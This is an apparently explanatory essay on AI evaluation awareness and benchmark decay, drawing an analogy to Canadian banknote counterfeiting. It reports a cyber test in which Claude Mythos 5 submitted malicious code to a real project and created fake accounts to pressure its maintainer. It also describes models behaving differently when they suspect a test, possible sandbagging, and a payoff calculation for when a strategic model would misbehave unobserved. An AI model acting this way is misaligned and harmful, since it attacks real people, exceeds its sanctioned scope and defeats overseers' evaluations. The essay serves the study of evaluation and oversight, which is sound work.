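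Much of this ability came from recognizing format. The team ran the models on 5,733 prompts that separated format from purpose, so that some ordinary requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. One version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing.

When the researchers reworded a set of questions about whether developers were overseeing the model, the Gemma model's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent. But a probe of its activations still separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the network contained information that the model's answers no longer reflected.

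Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures of awareness across the models. Of the 15 pairs, only one was significantly correlated. With about 35 models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.33 to count as significant, so the study could have missed moderate correlations. But the measures aren't interchangeable, so a developer who reports that a model has low evaluation awareness should say which measure they used.

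Another measure is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. This rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic figures that Li and colleagues cite. The reason for the rise is disputed, and there are at least three possible causes.

There are three possible explanations for why Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often says it is being tested. One is training on staged scenarios that resemble misbehaviour tests, which Anthropic later left out for Claude Opus 4.5. Another is ordinary reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues cite work on OpenAI's o3, in which reasoning about the grading process emerged from capability training alone. The third is that Sonnet 4.5 only became more likely to mention something it already noticed. Models that don't write out their reasoning voice suspicion less than 1 percent of the time,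 but they don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of being tested.

Removing the staged scenarios would fix only the first of the three causes, so it matters which one is responsible. Two training runs that differ only in those scenarios would settle much of the question, but they would be expensive at the scale of a commercial model.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0 percent of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 percent when they were told that a grader would assess the response, as one would expect from models that behave better under observation. But it fell further, to 12.2 percent, when they were told that the situation was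 real. Either statement may simply make a model more careful.

The scoring method affected the result too. There were significant effects in 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing when another model judged the responses, but in only one when a program searched for typical refusal phrases.

Steering is a more direct way to test for cause. Researchers record a model's activations on pairs of prompts, one implying a test and one implying ordinary use, and average the difference to get a direction v. While the model works, they change its activations h to

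h + a·v,

where a positive a pushes the model towards treating the situation as a test and a negative a pushes it away. They repeat this with random directions, because any disturbance might change what a model does.

Nayan and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way at three of its layers. This changed its rate of compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while steering in random directions had no such effect. Unexpectedly, the model became less safe when steered towards "test" and safer when steered towards ordinary use, the opposite of the Volkswagen pattern.

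Anthropic got the opposite result with Claude Opus 4.6. During automated audits, in which another model probes for misbehaviour, Anthropic suppressed four such directions one at a time. One of them, taken from prompts that contrasted testing with an ordinary conversation, had a clear effect. Suppressing it made the model voice less awareness of being tested and misbehave moderately more, mainly by following harmful instructions from the company deploying it and cooperating with harmful requests. The model still misbehaved less than an unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5.

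Both results are plausible. A model may behave better in a test because training rewarded good behaviour there, or worse because nothing in a simulation has consequences. Anthropic also suggests an innocent explanation for its result, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. Requests from real criminals look suspicious too, so suppressing the suspicion could remove a safeguard that works in ordinary use. An evaluator therefore can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model's score too favourable, and has to measure the direction of the effect for each model.

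### The attack that continued against a real target

A model's awareness of being tested sometimes explains less of its behavior than it seems to. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on simulated company networks with internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

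During the attack, the model's reasoning referred to the people it targeted as "personas". The obvious explanation is that it mistook real people for part of the exercise and would have stopped if it had known they were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary of its work so far. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements that implied or stated that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was live. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access simulated the outside world. Separately, the team asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

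After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. A section in the summary telling it not to attack did reduce the attacks, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also often attacked when they said an attack would do real harm.

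The replay was itself a simulation, so the model may not have believed the added statements. Mythos 5's reasoning often included the claim that its targets were simulated, but on poor grounds. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. Across the models tested, only 11 to 57 percent of attacks involved any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The belief that the target was simulated therefore looks more like a justification than a cause, though the experiment can't rule out that it played some part.

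Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks, but its reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in an alignment test, which may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the newer models' restraint is explained by better training or by greater awareness of being tested. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be very meaningful.

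Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. The incident is a good reason to follow this advice, because the model's reasoning described a situation involving real people as simulated.

### What would this cost to stage?

Disguising tests may be the wrong aim against a more strategic model. Such a model could behave well by default and look for situations that cannot be tests. It would only need to estimate how much work a situation would take to stage. Typing a question about seizing a country's missiles takes a minute, so the question is probably a test. Ten years of a company's emails, accounts and program code, all consistent with each other and with the day's news, would take more work to invent than any evaluator would do.

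Suppose the model gains G by misbehaving in a real situation and loses L if it does so in a test. Misbehaving pays on average when the probability that the situation is real exceeds

L / (G + L).

If getting caught is nine times as bad for a model as success is good, misbehaving is worthwhile only when the model estimates a more than 90 percent chance that the situation is real. It can easily reach that estimate in a situation that nobody has the resources to fake.

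*The Argument* adds that the evaluator has to get every detail right, while the model needs to find only one mistake. If a staged company has 100 details and each has a 1 percent chance of containing a visible error, the chance of at least one error is 63 percent. The details also have to agree with each other, and if each of the 4,950 pairs has a 0.1 percent chance of a contradiction, the chance of at least one is more than 99 percent. These calculations overstate the model's advantage, because real companies also have wrong dates and missing files. A mistake gives a test away only if it is of a kind that is rare in ordinary work.

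Current models don't seem to reason this way reliably. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 had access to the live internet, which nobody could have staged, and according to iTnews it described GitHub, which hosted the project, as "genuinely real". It still treated the developers there as part of the test. The argument therefore applies mainly to future models, and only to those that are both misaligned and strategic.

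The first of three main replies is to give the model less information, so that it has less to check. If evaluators do this only in tests, the model can tell a test from real use by how much information it gets. Developers would therefore have to restrict information in ordinary use too, and *The Argument* points out that the details that show a situation is real are often the ones the model needs for its job. A model doing accounting, for example, has to see the books. This reply works for tasks that need little context, such as translation or travel advice.

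Another reply is that simulation is getting easier, because a model can now invent the emails and play the colleagues. *The Argument* accepts that its central claim would be wrong if somebody could generate consistent environments for complex tasks with little effort. In AISI's replay, a small trial of this approach, the simulator was good enough for the researchers to draw conclusions about seven models, but GPT-6 Astra recognized that it was a simulation. As models improve, they will get better at both simulating environments and detecting simulations, and it isn't obvious which ability will improve more.

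The third reply is to use situations that already exist. An AI company that wants to know whether a model would sabotage research can copy a real research project from its own servers, at a tiny fraction of the cost of inventing one. This is the best of the three replies, but it can't supply situations that have never occurred, such as a model's first chance to control something dangerous. The copy also has to be cut off from the world, and a model may notice that an email gets no reply or that the project's deadline has passed.

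### Four remedies and their evidence

*Realistic environments.* An evaluator can measure which tests are recognizable as tests, then repair them. The questions in EvalDetectBench help locate what reveals a test. GPT-5.4 almost never judged transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work to be tests when asked about the motive behind the task, but when asked where the transcript came from, its average score on the same transcripts was above 0.89. The tasks themselves were convincing, so the evaluator should work on how the benchmark presents them. Varying the format is an easy first step, given how much the open models relied on it. But the probe results suggest that a model can stop calling something a test while its activations still mark it as one.

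To replay a conversation, the evaluator takes a real one, removes the last reply and has the new model write it again. This removes the most obvious signs of staging, since real people wrote the requests, but the earlier replies still come from another model. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages, the identity of the original model still explained 8 to 11 percent of the variation in scores. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models. Replay suits chat better than work with tools, because the new model may open a file or run a command that the original never did, and somebody then has to simulate the result.

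Steering lets an evaluator rerun a test while reducing the model's suspicion that it is being tested. When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.6, misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage, framing people for crimes, deception and flattery. Scores on two sets of biology questions did not rise, so there was no sign of sandbagging there.

These results are less reassuring because the model still showed signs of suspecting a test after steering. Anthropic translated the model's activations into text at 50 points in each blackmail transcript and looked for any mention of a test. Steering made such mentions much less common, but they remained fairly frequent. This method may overstate the suspicion, because one mention among the 50 points was enough to flag a transcript. If the translation wrongly mentioned a test 2 percent of the time, it would flag 64 percent of transcripts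 from a model with no awareness of being tested. Stronger steering also starts to produce garbled output, so an evaluator can't simply increase it until the suspicion disappears.

*Unannounced checks in deployment.* The evaluator mixes occasional checks into the model's ordinary work. Measuring a car on the road works for the same reason, since a car that runs cleanly only in the laboratory gains nothing if the measurement happens elsewhere. Even perfect disguise has limits, though. If a fraction f of the situations are checks and the model can't tell which, its first act of misbehaviour falls in a check with probability f, however rarely it misbehaves. After m acts, the chance that at least one fell in a check is

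1 − (1 − f)^m.

If 1 situation in 100 is a check, the chance that at least one of a model's bad acts falls in a check is 1 percent after the first act, 63 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 300. Unannounced checks are therefore good for catching habits such as faking test results, but they are likely to miss a model that acts only once, when it matters. After finding no research sabotage by three Anthropic models, UK AISI raised a similar concern that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success.

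The checks also must not cause harm. Any malicious code or message that the model produces in a check must not reach real people or systems. Customers should know from their contract that checks take place, but not when.

### Reporting a score from a recognisable test

UK AISI tested whether models would continue an attempt at sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 never. AISI advised caution in interpreting the results, partly because evaluation awareness is increasing. That caution applies much more to Opus 4.7's zero than to Mythos Preview's 7 percent, because a model might avoid sabotage if it recognises the test, but any sabotage it does commit is still bad behaviour, even if it recognised the test.

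| Result in a recognised test | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| The model behaved well | It can behave well, but may not do so in ordinary use |
| The model misbehaved | There is a problem to investigate, even if the model called the situation a simulation |
| The model scored high on ability | It probably has the ability, unless recognising the test helped it find the answers, as with BrowseComp |
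| The model scored low on ability | It may lack the ability, or it may be sandbagging |

The evaluator can start by splitting the runs according to whether the model voiced suspicion, since a number is more useful than a general caution. Suppose a model misbehaved in 10 of 1,000 runs, or 1 percent. It voiced suspicion in 800 runs and misbehaved in 4 of them. In the other 200 runs, it misbehaved in 6. The rate without voiced suspicion is 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 6 percent. The evaluator should report this rate first, though it could still be too low because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The two groups of runs may also contain different tasks, so the evaluator should compare runs on similar tasks where possible.

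The same split can show that a clean record is weak evidence. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 runs, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the true rate. But if the model voiced suspicion in 980 of those runs, only the other 20 are useful evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to 15 percent.

Nayan and colleagues recommend running each task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and reporting the gap between the results. Evaluators should keep the gap's sign so that readers can see whether the model behaved better or worse in the obvious test. They also need to know how large a gap chance alone produces. When Nayan and colleagues ran identical harmless prompts twice, the results differed by only 0.14 percentage points on average.

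A report on the first example might then read: "The model misbehaved in 3 percent of the 200 runs in which it voiced no suspicion of a test (95 percent interval 1 to 6), and in 1 percent of all 1,000 runs. When we asked it to tell these transcripts from ordinary use, its AUROC was 0.85. We did not check whether it recognised the test in any of the 200 runs without saying so."

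## Watching for fakes in use and replacing the test in time

A test becomes easier to fake with age, however carefully an evaluator words its scores, because questions leak and each returned score reveals a little about the test. Banknotes also become easier to fake, so central banks count the fakes found in circulation and try to have a new design ready before there are too many. Canada's central bank was late with a new design around 2000 and later published a frank account of why.

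### How Canada fell behind

The Bank of Canada used to issue a new series about every 15 years. Moxley, Meubus and Brown, in *The Canadian Journey*, explain that counterfeiters make better copies as they become familiar with a design. The 1954 series lasted 13 years before it was heavily counterfeited, and the multicoloured notes of the 1970s then reduced counterfeiting. The series that began in 1986 added a foil patch to notes of $20 and above. The patch changed from gold to green when tilted, which colour copiers couldn't reproduce. It took 16 years to develop and worked for most of the 1990s.

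Its success made a replacement seem less urgent. Counterfeiting stayed fairly low until the mid-1990s, debit cards were spreading, and some observers expected cash to disappear. The government was also cutting costs. The Bank's note-issuing department asked for a new series but didn't get approval until 1997. The Bank decided buying security features would be cheaper than inventing them.

The Bank then planned the series around an experimental material called Luminus, a layer of polymer between two sheets of paper. A trial with 100,000 notes found no major problems. But in December 1999, about a year before the first note was due, the technology's owner withdrew its offer to supply the material. The Bank issued the new $10 note in January 2001 on cotton paper, with three shiny printed maple leaves as an improvised substitute for the image inside Luminus. The $5 note followed a year later.

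By then counterfeiters had learned to copy the foil patch. In 2001, fake $100 notes with good paper, fluorescent marks and an imitation patch began turning up in shops between Windsor and Montréal. Some shops put up signs refusing all $100 notes, and the media reported it. At the peak, about 10 percent of Canadian retailers had such signs. According to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025), a single operation in Windsor had put about 70,000 of these fakes into circulation.

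Counterfeiting then peaked in 2004, when the rate was 470 ppm for all notes, 601 ppm for the $20 and 1,292 ppm for the $10. The $10 design was only three years old, but it was not much harder to copy than the previous one.

### What brought the fakes down

In 2002 the Bank adopted a strategy with four parts: better notes, public education, help for police and prosecutors, and faster withdrawal of old notes. The better notes had a holographic stripe, a watermark, a colour-shifting thread and a number that was complete only when someone held the note up to the light. The Bank also began showing each new note to the public weeks or months before issuing it, so that shops could learn the features and manufacturers could adjust their machines.

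The number of fakes found in circulation fell from 552,700 in 2004 to 287,088 in 2006, according to the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006*. The total can't show which part of the strategy worked, but a rough comparison is possible because the Bank upgraded different notes at different times. The table uses counts of passed fakes from the RCMP, Canada's federal police.

| Note | Upgraded | Passed in 2004 | Passed in 2005 | Passed in 2006 |
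|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | November 2006 | 13,932 | 13,202 | 16,813 |
| $10 | 2005 | 123,400 | 164,982 | 64,301 |
| $20 | 2004 | 360,160 | 166,103 | 171,690 |
| $50 | 2004 | 22,052 | 28,940 | 18,749 |
| $100 | 2004 | 33,424 | 29,068 | 15,527 |

Fakes of the $20 fell by 54 percent in the year after its upgrade. Fakes of the $10 rose by 34 percent in that year, then fell by 61 percent after the $10 got its own upgrade. The $5 wasn't upgraded until the end of 2006, and its fakes fell by only 5 percent in 2005, then rose by 27 percent in 2006. If policing or education had caused most of the decline, we would expect fakes of the $10 to fall along with those of the $20. Some counterfeiters probably switched from the $20 to the $10, which exaggerates the contrast, and the $50 doesn't fit the pattern. Still, the timing is hard to explain unless the new features mattered a lot.

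The designs that counterfeiters chose to copy are further evidence. At the end of 2006, an estimated 87 percent of notes in active circulation (excluding the $5) came from the new series, yet nearly three-quarters of the fakes imitated older ones. These figures imply that the older designs had nearly 20 times as many fakes per genuine note as the new series. The true ratio was probably lower, because more of the old notes were in use earlier in the year.

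Withdrawal mattered because a counterfeiter can avoid a new feature by copying a note that never had it. The RCMP's *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007) points out that as old notes became rare, cashiers also looked at them more closely. Even so, a spate of fakes appeared in 2002 and 2003, copying a series that had long been out of circulation.

Police were most useful against the groups that the new features didn't stop. The RCMP concluded that the striped notes had driven out hobbyists, but that well-financed professionals still copied them. In June 2006, Toronto police broke up a group that was copying the striped $10, $20, $50 and $100 notes, and attributed over $9 million in counterfeits to it. The RCMP's specialist teams can't explain the first part of the decline in counterfeiting, though, because the RCMP didn't set them up until 2006.

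Some of the decline may have happened because organised criminals were moving into credit and debit card fraud, which the RCMP put at almost $400 million a year, compared with $4 million for counterfeit money. Similarly, cheating on an AI evaluation may decline only because developers have stopped caring about that test.

The striped notes did not resist counterfeiting for long. In 2008, counterfeiters passed more than 63,700 copies of the striped $100, mostly in Toronto and Montréal, where 7 to 8 percent of businesses put up refusal signs. The Bank began replacing the series with polymer notes in 2011. By the time polymer notes made up 75 percent of notes in circulation, their counterfeiting rate was 0.56 parts per million, according to Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate 'extremely low' for Canadian polymer notes*.

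### Current rates in Canada and the euro area

The Bank of Canada aims to keep counterfeiting below 30 ppm. The rate was 36 ppm in 2014 and 9 ppm in 2024, the latest figure in the Bank of Canada's *Currency*.

The counterfeiting rate has probably risen since. Provisional figures in the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* show 42,175 passed fakes in 2025, up from 22,478 the year before. If the number of genuine notes barely changed, the rate is now about 17 ppm, still well within the limit. Seizures tripled to 143,004.

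Counterfeiters' methods have also changed. Offset presses, which the National Research Council associated with professionals, produced less than 1 percent of the fakes passed or seized in 2014 and 60 percent in 2025. Ink-jet fakes also increased almost sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, so opportunists are still active. Schroeder and Scott-Doornink (2023) reported in *Counterfeit currency* that investigators were finding polymer fakes good enough to pass.

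This time the Bank started on replacements while the counterfeiting rate was low. It unveiled a new $20 note on 3 September 2026, which it will issue in early 2027 (Bank of Canada, 2026). A new $5 will follow soon after, and the Bank has begun work on security features for the $50 and $100, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

The counterfeit rate in the euro area fell from 18 ppm in 2024 (Mitchell, *Euro Counterfeits Go into Reverse*) to 14 ppm in 2025, one of the lowest since the currency began (European Central Bank, *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025*, 2026). The European Central Bank is nevertheless planning a third series of notes. In January 2025 it chose the motifs for two possible themes: European culture, and rivers and birds.

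### What a count of fakes leaves out

As with the superdollar, these rates include only fakes that somebody found. They can even fall because people have stopped checking.

The usual rate also doesn't show how many fakes are circulating at any moment. If the situation is stable,

fakes in circulation = fakes found per year × average years before someone finds one.

When 14 fakes are found per year for every million notes in circulation, fakes that last three months on average make up 3.5 of every million notes. If they are good enough to last two years, they make up 28 of every million, although the published rate is the same. Chant argues in *The Canadian Experience with Counterfeiting* that a central bank therefore has to estimate the stock of circulating fakes to judge the threat.

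The rate of passed fakes also depends on the number of genuine notes. Between 2014 and 2024, the number of passed fakes in Canada fell by 64 percent, but the rate fell by 75 percent because there were more genuine notes. Many notes are kept as savings. If half of all genuine notes never change hands, the rate among notes in use is twice the published one. Mitchell reports in *2025 Summarised* that Duncan Reid, the specialist who described how analysts make simulated fakes, has proposed basing the rate on notes used in transactions.

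Changes in how people pay can greatly affect the number of fakes passed. In Canada, that number fell by 44 percent between 2019 and 2020, although the banknotes had not become harder to copy. The pandemic had led people to use other ways of paying.

Seizures help because they reveal fakes that haven't reached the public yet. In Canada they rose from 6,355 in 2020 to 53,630 in 2022, while the number of passed fakes fell slightly. Passed fakes then rose in each of the next three years, so the seizures look like an early warning, though an unreliable one, since a single raid or more active policing can produce the same jump. Passed and seized fakes also need to be counted separately. In its 2007 report, the RCMP says that over 648,000 fakes were passed in 2004, but the report's own table shows about 553,000 passed and 95,000 seized.

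When a central bank sorts banknotes, its machines catch fakes that got past everyone else. The bank can track these as a share of all detected fakes. If that share rises from 5 to 15 percent while the total number detected stays the same, the fakes have probably improved, or people are checking less.

For an AI evaluator, a passed fake is a false score that somebody relied on, and a seized fake is cheating that the evaluator caught before publishing the result. The evaluator should count the two separately and report how many runs it checked, because a count of zero means little if no runs were checked.

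AI evaluators can also estimate what they missed in a way that central banks can't. A fake banknote leaves circulation when someone finds it, but two reviewers can check the same transcripts independently. If one finds a cases of cheating, the other finds b, and m cases appear on both lists, the total is roughly

N = ab / m.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 cases and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. Together they have found 50 different cases, and the estimated total is 60, so they probably missed about 10. If both reviewers overlook the same kinds of cheating, the true number is higher.

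### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that experts had selected from a larger benchmark. It became the standard test of programming ability. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the test, and advised other developers to do the same.

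The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible. It examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks, usually that the grading program rejected correct repairs. Some tasks required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned, and others tested for repairs that nobody had asked for.

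That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. A model that failed only these tasks would score 83.6 percent, so the best models had almost no room left to improve honestly.

Some models passed faulty tasks. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, the grading program required a setting that the instructions didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

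OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained that way, or that the earlier rise in scores was fake. OpenAI's conclusion is most convincing for the last few points, where a model could gain more by remembering the benchmark than by programming better.

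OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but it stopped being useful even faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

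A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70 percent. The 80.3 percent score therefore includes at least 10 points from broken tasks. Some of those tasks have grading programs that accept incomplete repairs, which would make them easier to pass.

The two benchmarks shared a weakness because both took their tasks from past changes to software projects and graded models with tests that programmers had written to check those particular changes. SWE-bench Pro was harder, but like Canada's $10 note of 2001, it did not remove the old design's main weakness. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write tasks specifically for testing models. Such a benchmark would still be vulnerable to BenchJack's attacks if the model could tamper with the grader.

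### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC Prize has replaced its reasoning test twice. The first two versions use the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier. The third, ARC-AGI-3, puts the model in game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

| Version | Date | Model | Test set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | Semi-private grid puzzles | 53% |
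| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | Semi-private grid puzzles | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Grid puzzles, reported by ARC Prize | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models at launch | Interactive environments | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |
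| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |

*ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet and colleagues (May 2025), reports the scores for o3, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports the launch result. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) and gives the score for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

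The set-up can matter more than the choice of model. On ARC-AGI-3, the adapted set-up raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points, to 100 percent. On the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, about 9 points more than Astra. A reader who sees only the 100 and 79 percent would conclude that Astra is better at the test. Astra's adapted score shows what the model can do with suitable support, and its standard score allows a fair comparison with Fable.

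o3's fall from 53 to 3 percent doesn't show that its first score was fake, because ARC Prize made the second version harder on purpose. A harder successor gives models room to improve again. To find out whether an old score was real, an evaluator needs a new test of the same difficulty.

### How to tell progress from leakage

Suppose a model scores 82 percent on the old form of a test and 71 percent on a fresh form of equal difficulty, with 500 questions on each. The standard error of the difference is

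√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 500) = 0.027, or 2.7 points.

The 11-point gap is about four standard errors. If the model were equally good at both forms, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 30,000 comparisons. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 16 points.

The model may still have made progress. Suppose last year's model scored 60 percent on the old form when that form was new, and also scores 60 percent on the fresh one. The published score rose by 22 points, but the new model is only 11 points better on fresh questions, so about half of the apparent progress is real.

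Leaked questions are the obvious explanation for the rest, but there are others:

- The fresh form may be harder than intended, or cover newer material that the model never learned.
- The new answer key may contain more mistakes.
- The two runs may have used different tools, time limits or numbers of attempts.
- The developer may have chosen this version of the model because it did well on the old form, which favours lucky versions even if nothing leaked.
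- The questions may come in groups. If closely related questions make the true standard error twice as large, the gap is only two standard errors.

Last year's model helps with the first two. If it had scored 55 percent on the fresh form instead of 60, that form would appear to be 5 points harder, leaving 6 points of the gap unexplained. Chance could easily explain those 6 points, since their standard error is about 4 points now that the calculation uses four scores instead of two. Running several older models gives a better estimate of the form's difficulty.

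Planning for this comparison from the start is safer. The evaluator writes 1,000 questions, randomly splits them into two forms, releases one and keeps the other private. The forms then differ in difficulty only by chance, and nobody has to recreate the style of the original questions two years later.

A fresh form can't detect every kind of fake. A model that fools the grader, or behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, can score the same on both the old form and the new one. The evaluator still has to read transcripts and check what the model does in ordinary use.

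### What to monitor after release

The most direct check is whether models with higher scores still do better work. For a programming model, the evaluator could follow a random sample of its changes to real software and record how many the maintainers have to undo within a month. If one model scores 85 percent on the benchmark and another scores 70, but maintainers undo 12 percent of the changes from each, the benchmark has probably stopped measuring something these users need.

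Users tend to give better models harder work, which can hide a real difference between the models. The evaluator can prevent this by assigning comparable tasks to the two models at random. It should also keep the sample out of the developer's training data.

An evaluator without access to a model's users can still run new models on the locked form, ask them to recall test questions and check a random sample of the answer key. These checks need a fixed schedule. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after progress had slowed, when developers had already been reporting scores on it for about 18 months.

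### Fixing the thresholds in advance

The Bank of Canada's 30 ppm limit is useful partly because the Bank chose it before knowing next year's count. An evaluator who decides how serious a problem is only after it appears will be tempted to keep using a popular test. The numbers below are a starting point for a test with 500 questions.

| What the evaluator finds | Investigate | Stop using the test |
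|---|---|---|
| Models score higher on the released form than on a fresh one | A gap of 3 standard errors, or about 8 points | The same gap on a second fresh form |
| Models can recall hidden answers | Any confirmed case | More than 5% of questions |
| Questions or grading are faulty | More than 2% of a random sample | More than 10% |
| Published passes turn out to be fake | Any confirmed case | More than 1% of passes |
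| The best score approaches the highest that an honest model could get | Within 20 points | Within 5 points |

The first threshold is 3 standard errors instead of the usual 2 because an evaluator makes many comparisons. With 20 honest models, a threshold of 2 would raise at least one false alarm about 37 percent of the time. A threshold of 3 reduces this to about 3 percent.

The last row is different because scores can get too close to the maximum even if nobody has faked anything. The test is then still useful as a basic check that a new model hasn't lost an old ability, but it can no longer show which of two strong models is better.

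### Keeping a successor ready

Canada's replacement was late and depended on one supplier. Moxley and colleagues say the Bank learned that it must do research continuously and always have a contingency plan. For an evaluator, this means keeping a locked form ready to release immediately and developing a second test with tasks from a different source.

The evaluator can use the rate at which scores are rising to work out when to start building a new test. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose by about 7 points a month. If a successor takes six months to build and the old test stops being useful at 90 percent, the evaluator has to start when the best score reaches about 47 percent, which will feel early, as a new series of notes must have in 1995.

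Before release, the replacement test needs the same adversarial analysis as the original. The evaluator should also publish the new test's format and some sample questions a few weeks ahead, as the Bank of Canada now does with its notes, so that developers can make their systems work with it. Otherwise, some low scores will reflect technical problems.

### Withdrawing or relabelling old results

A new test does little good if buyers keep relying on scores from the old one. Developers can keep quoting a high score on the old test in sales material for years, just as counterfeiters kept copying a banknote series that Canadians hardly used any more.

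It is better to keep old scores, labelled with the date, the set-up and the reason for doubt, because deleting them would make past claims harder to check. Epoch AI does something similar on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now marks the benchmark "Flawed" and notes that the group significantly upgraded its test set-up in February 2026. That note warns readers against directly comparing scores from before and after the upgrade.

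If the evaluator has evidence that a score was fake, it should withdraw the score and tell the people who relied on it. They may have to reconsider a purchase or a release. A company that judged a model safe because it scored low on a dangerous capability should repeat the test before relying on that judgment again.

### The cost of replacing a test too often

Writing a new test for every model would guard against leaks, but each replacement costs the test's users money and makes results harder to compare over time. The Bank of Canada spent close to $20 million developing its polymer series, while banks, shops and other businesses spent an estimated $100 million adjusting their machines. Developers similarly have to adapt their systems to a new benchmark, and small research groups may not be able to keep up.

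To compare scores across versions, the evaluator can run the same models on both and estimate how much harder the new version is. Each estimate has some error, and the errors build up. If each has a typical error of 2 points and they are independent, the error after k replacements is

2√k points.

Replacing the test every year for three years gives an error of about 3.5 points, and replacing it every quarter gives about 7. With quarterly replacement, a real improvement of 5 points over those three years could go undetected.

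How often to replace a test depends on what people use it for. Someone choosing between two models today needs fresh questions and can ignore last year's scores. A government tracking a dangerous capability over several years needs comparable results, and should be willing to pay for a large, locked version of the test that it uses rarely and only on machines it controls.

Most evaluators need both. They could, say, replace the released questions every six months and use the locked form once a year to measure the trend. They should also run older models on each new version of the test while those models are still available, because outsiders can't test a withdrawn model unless its weights are public.
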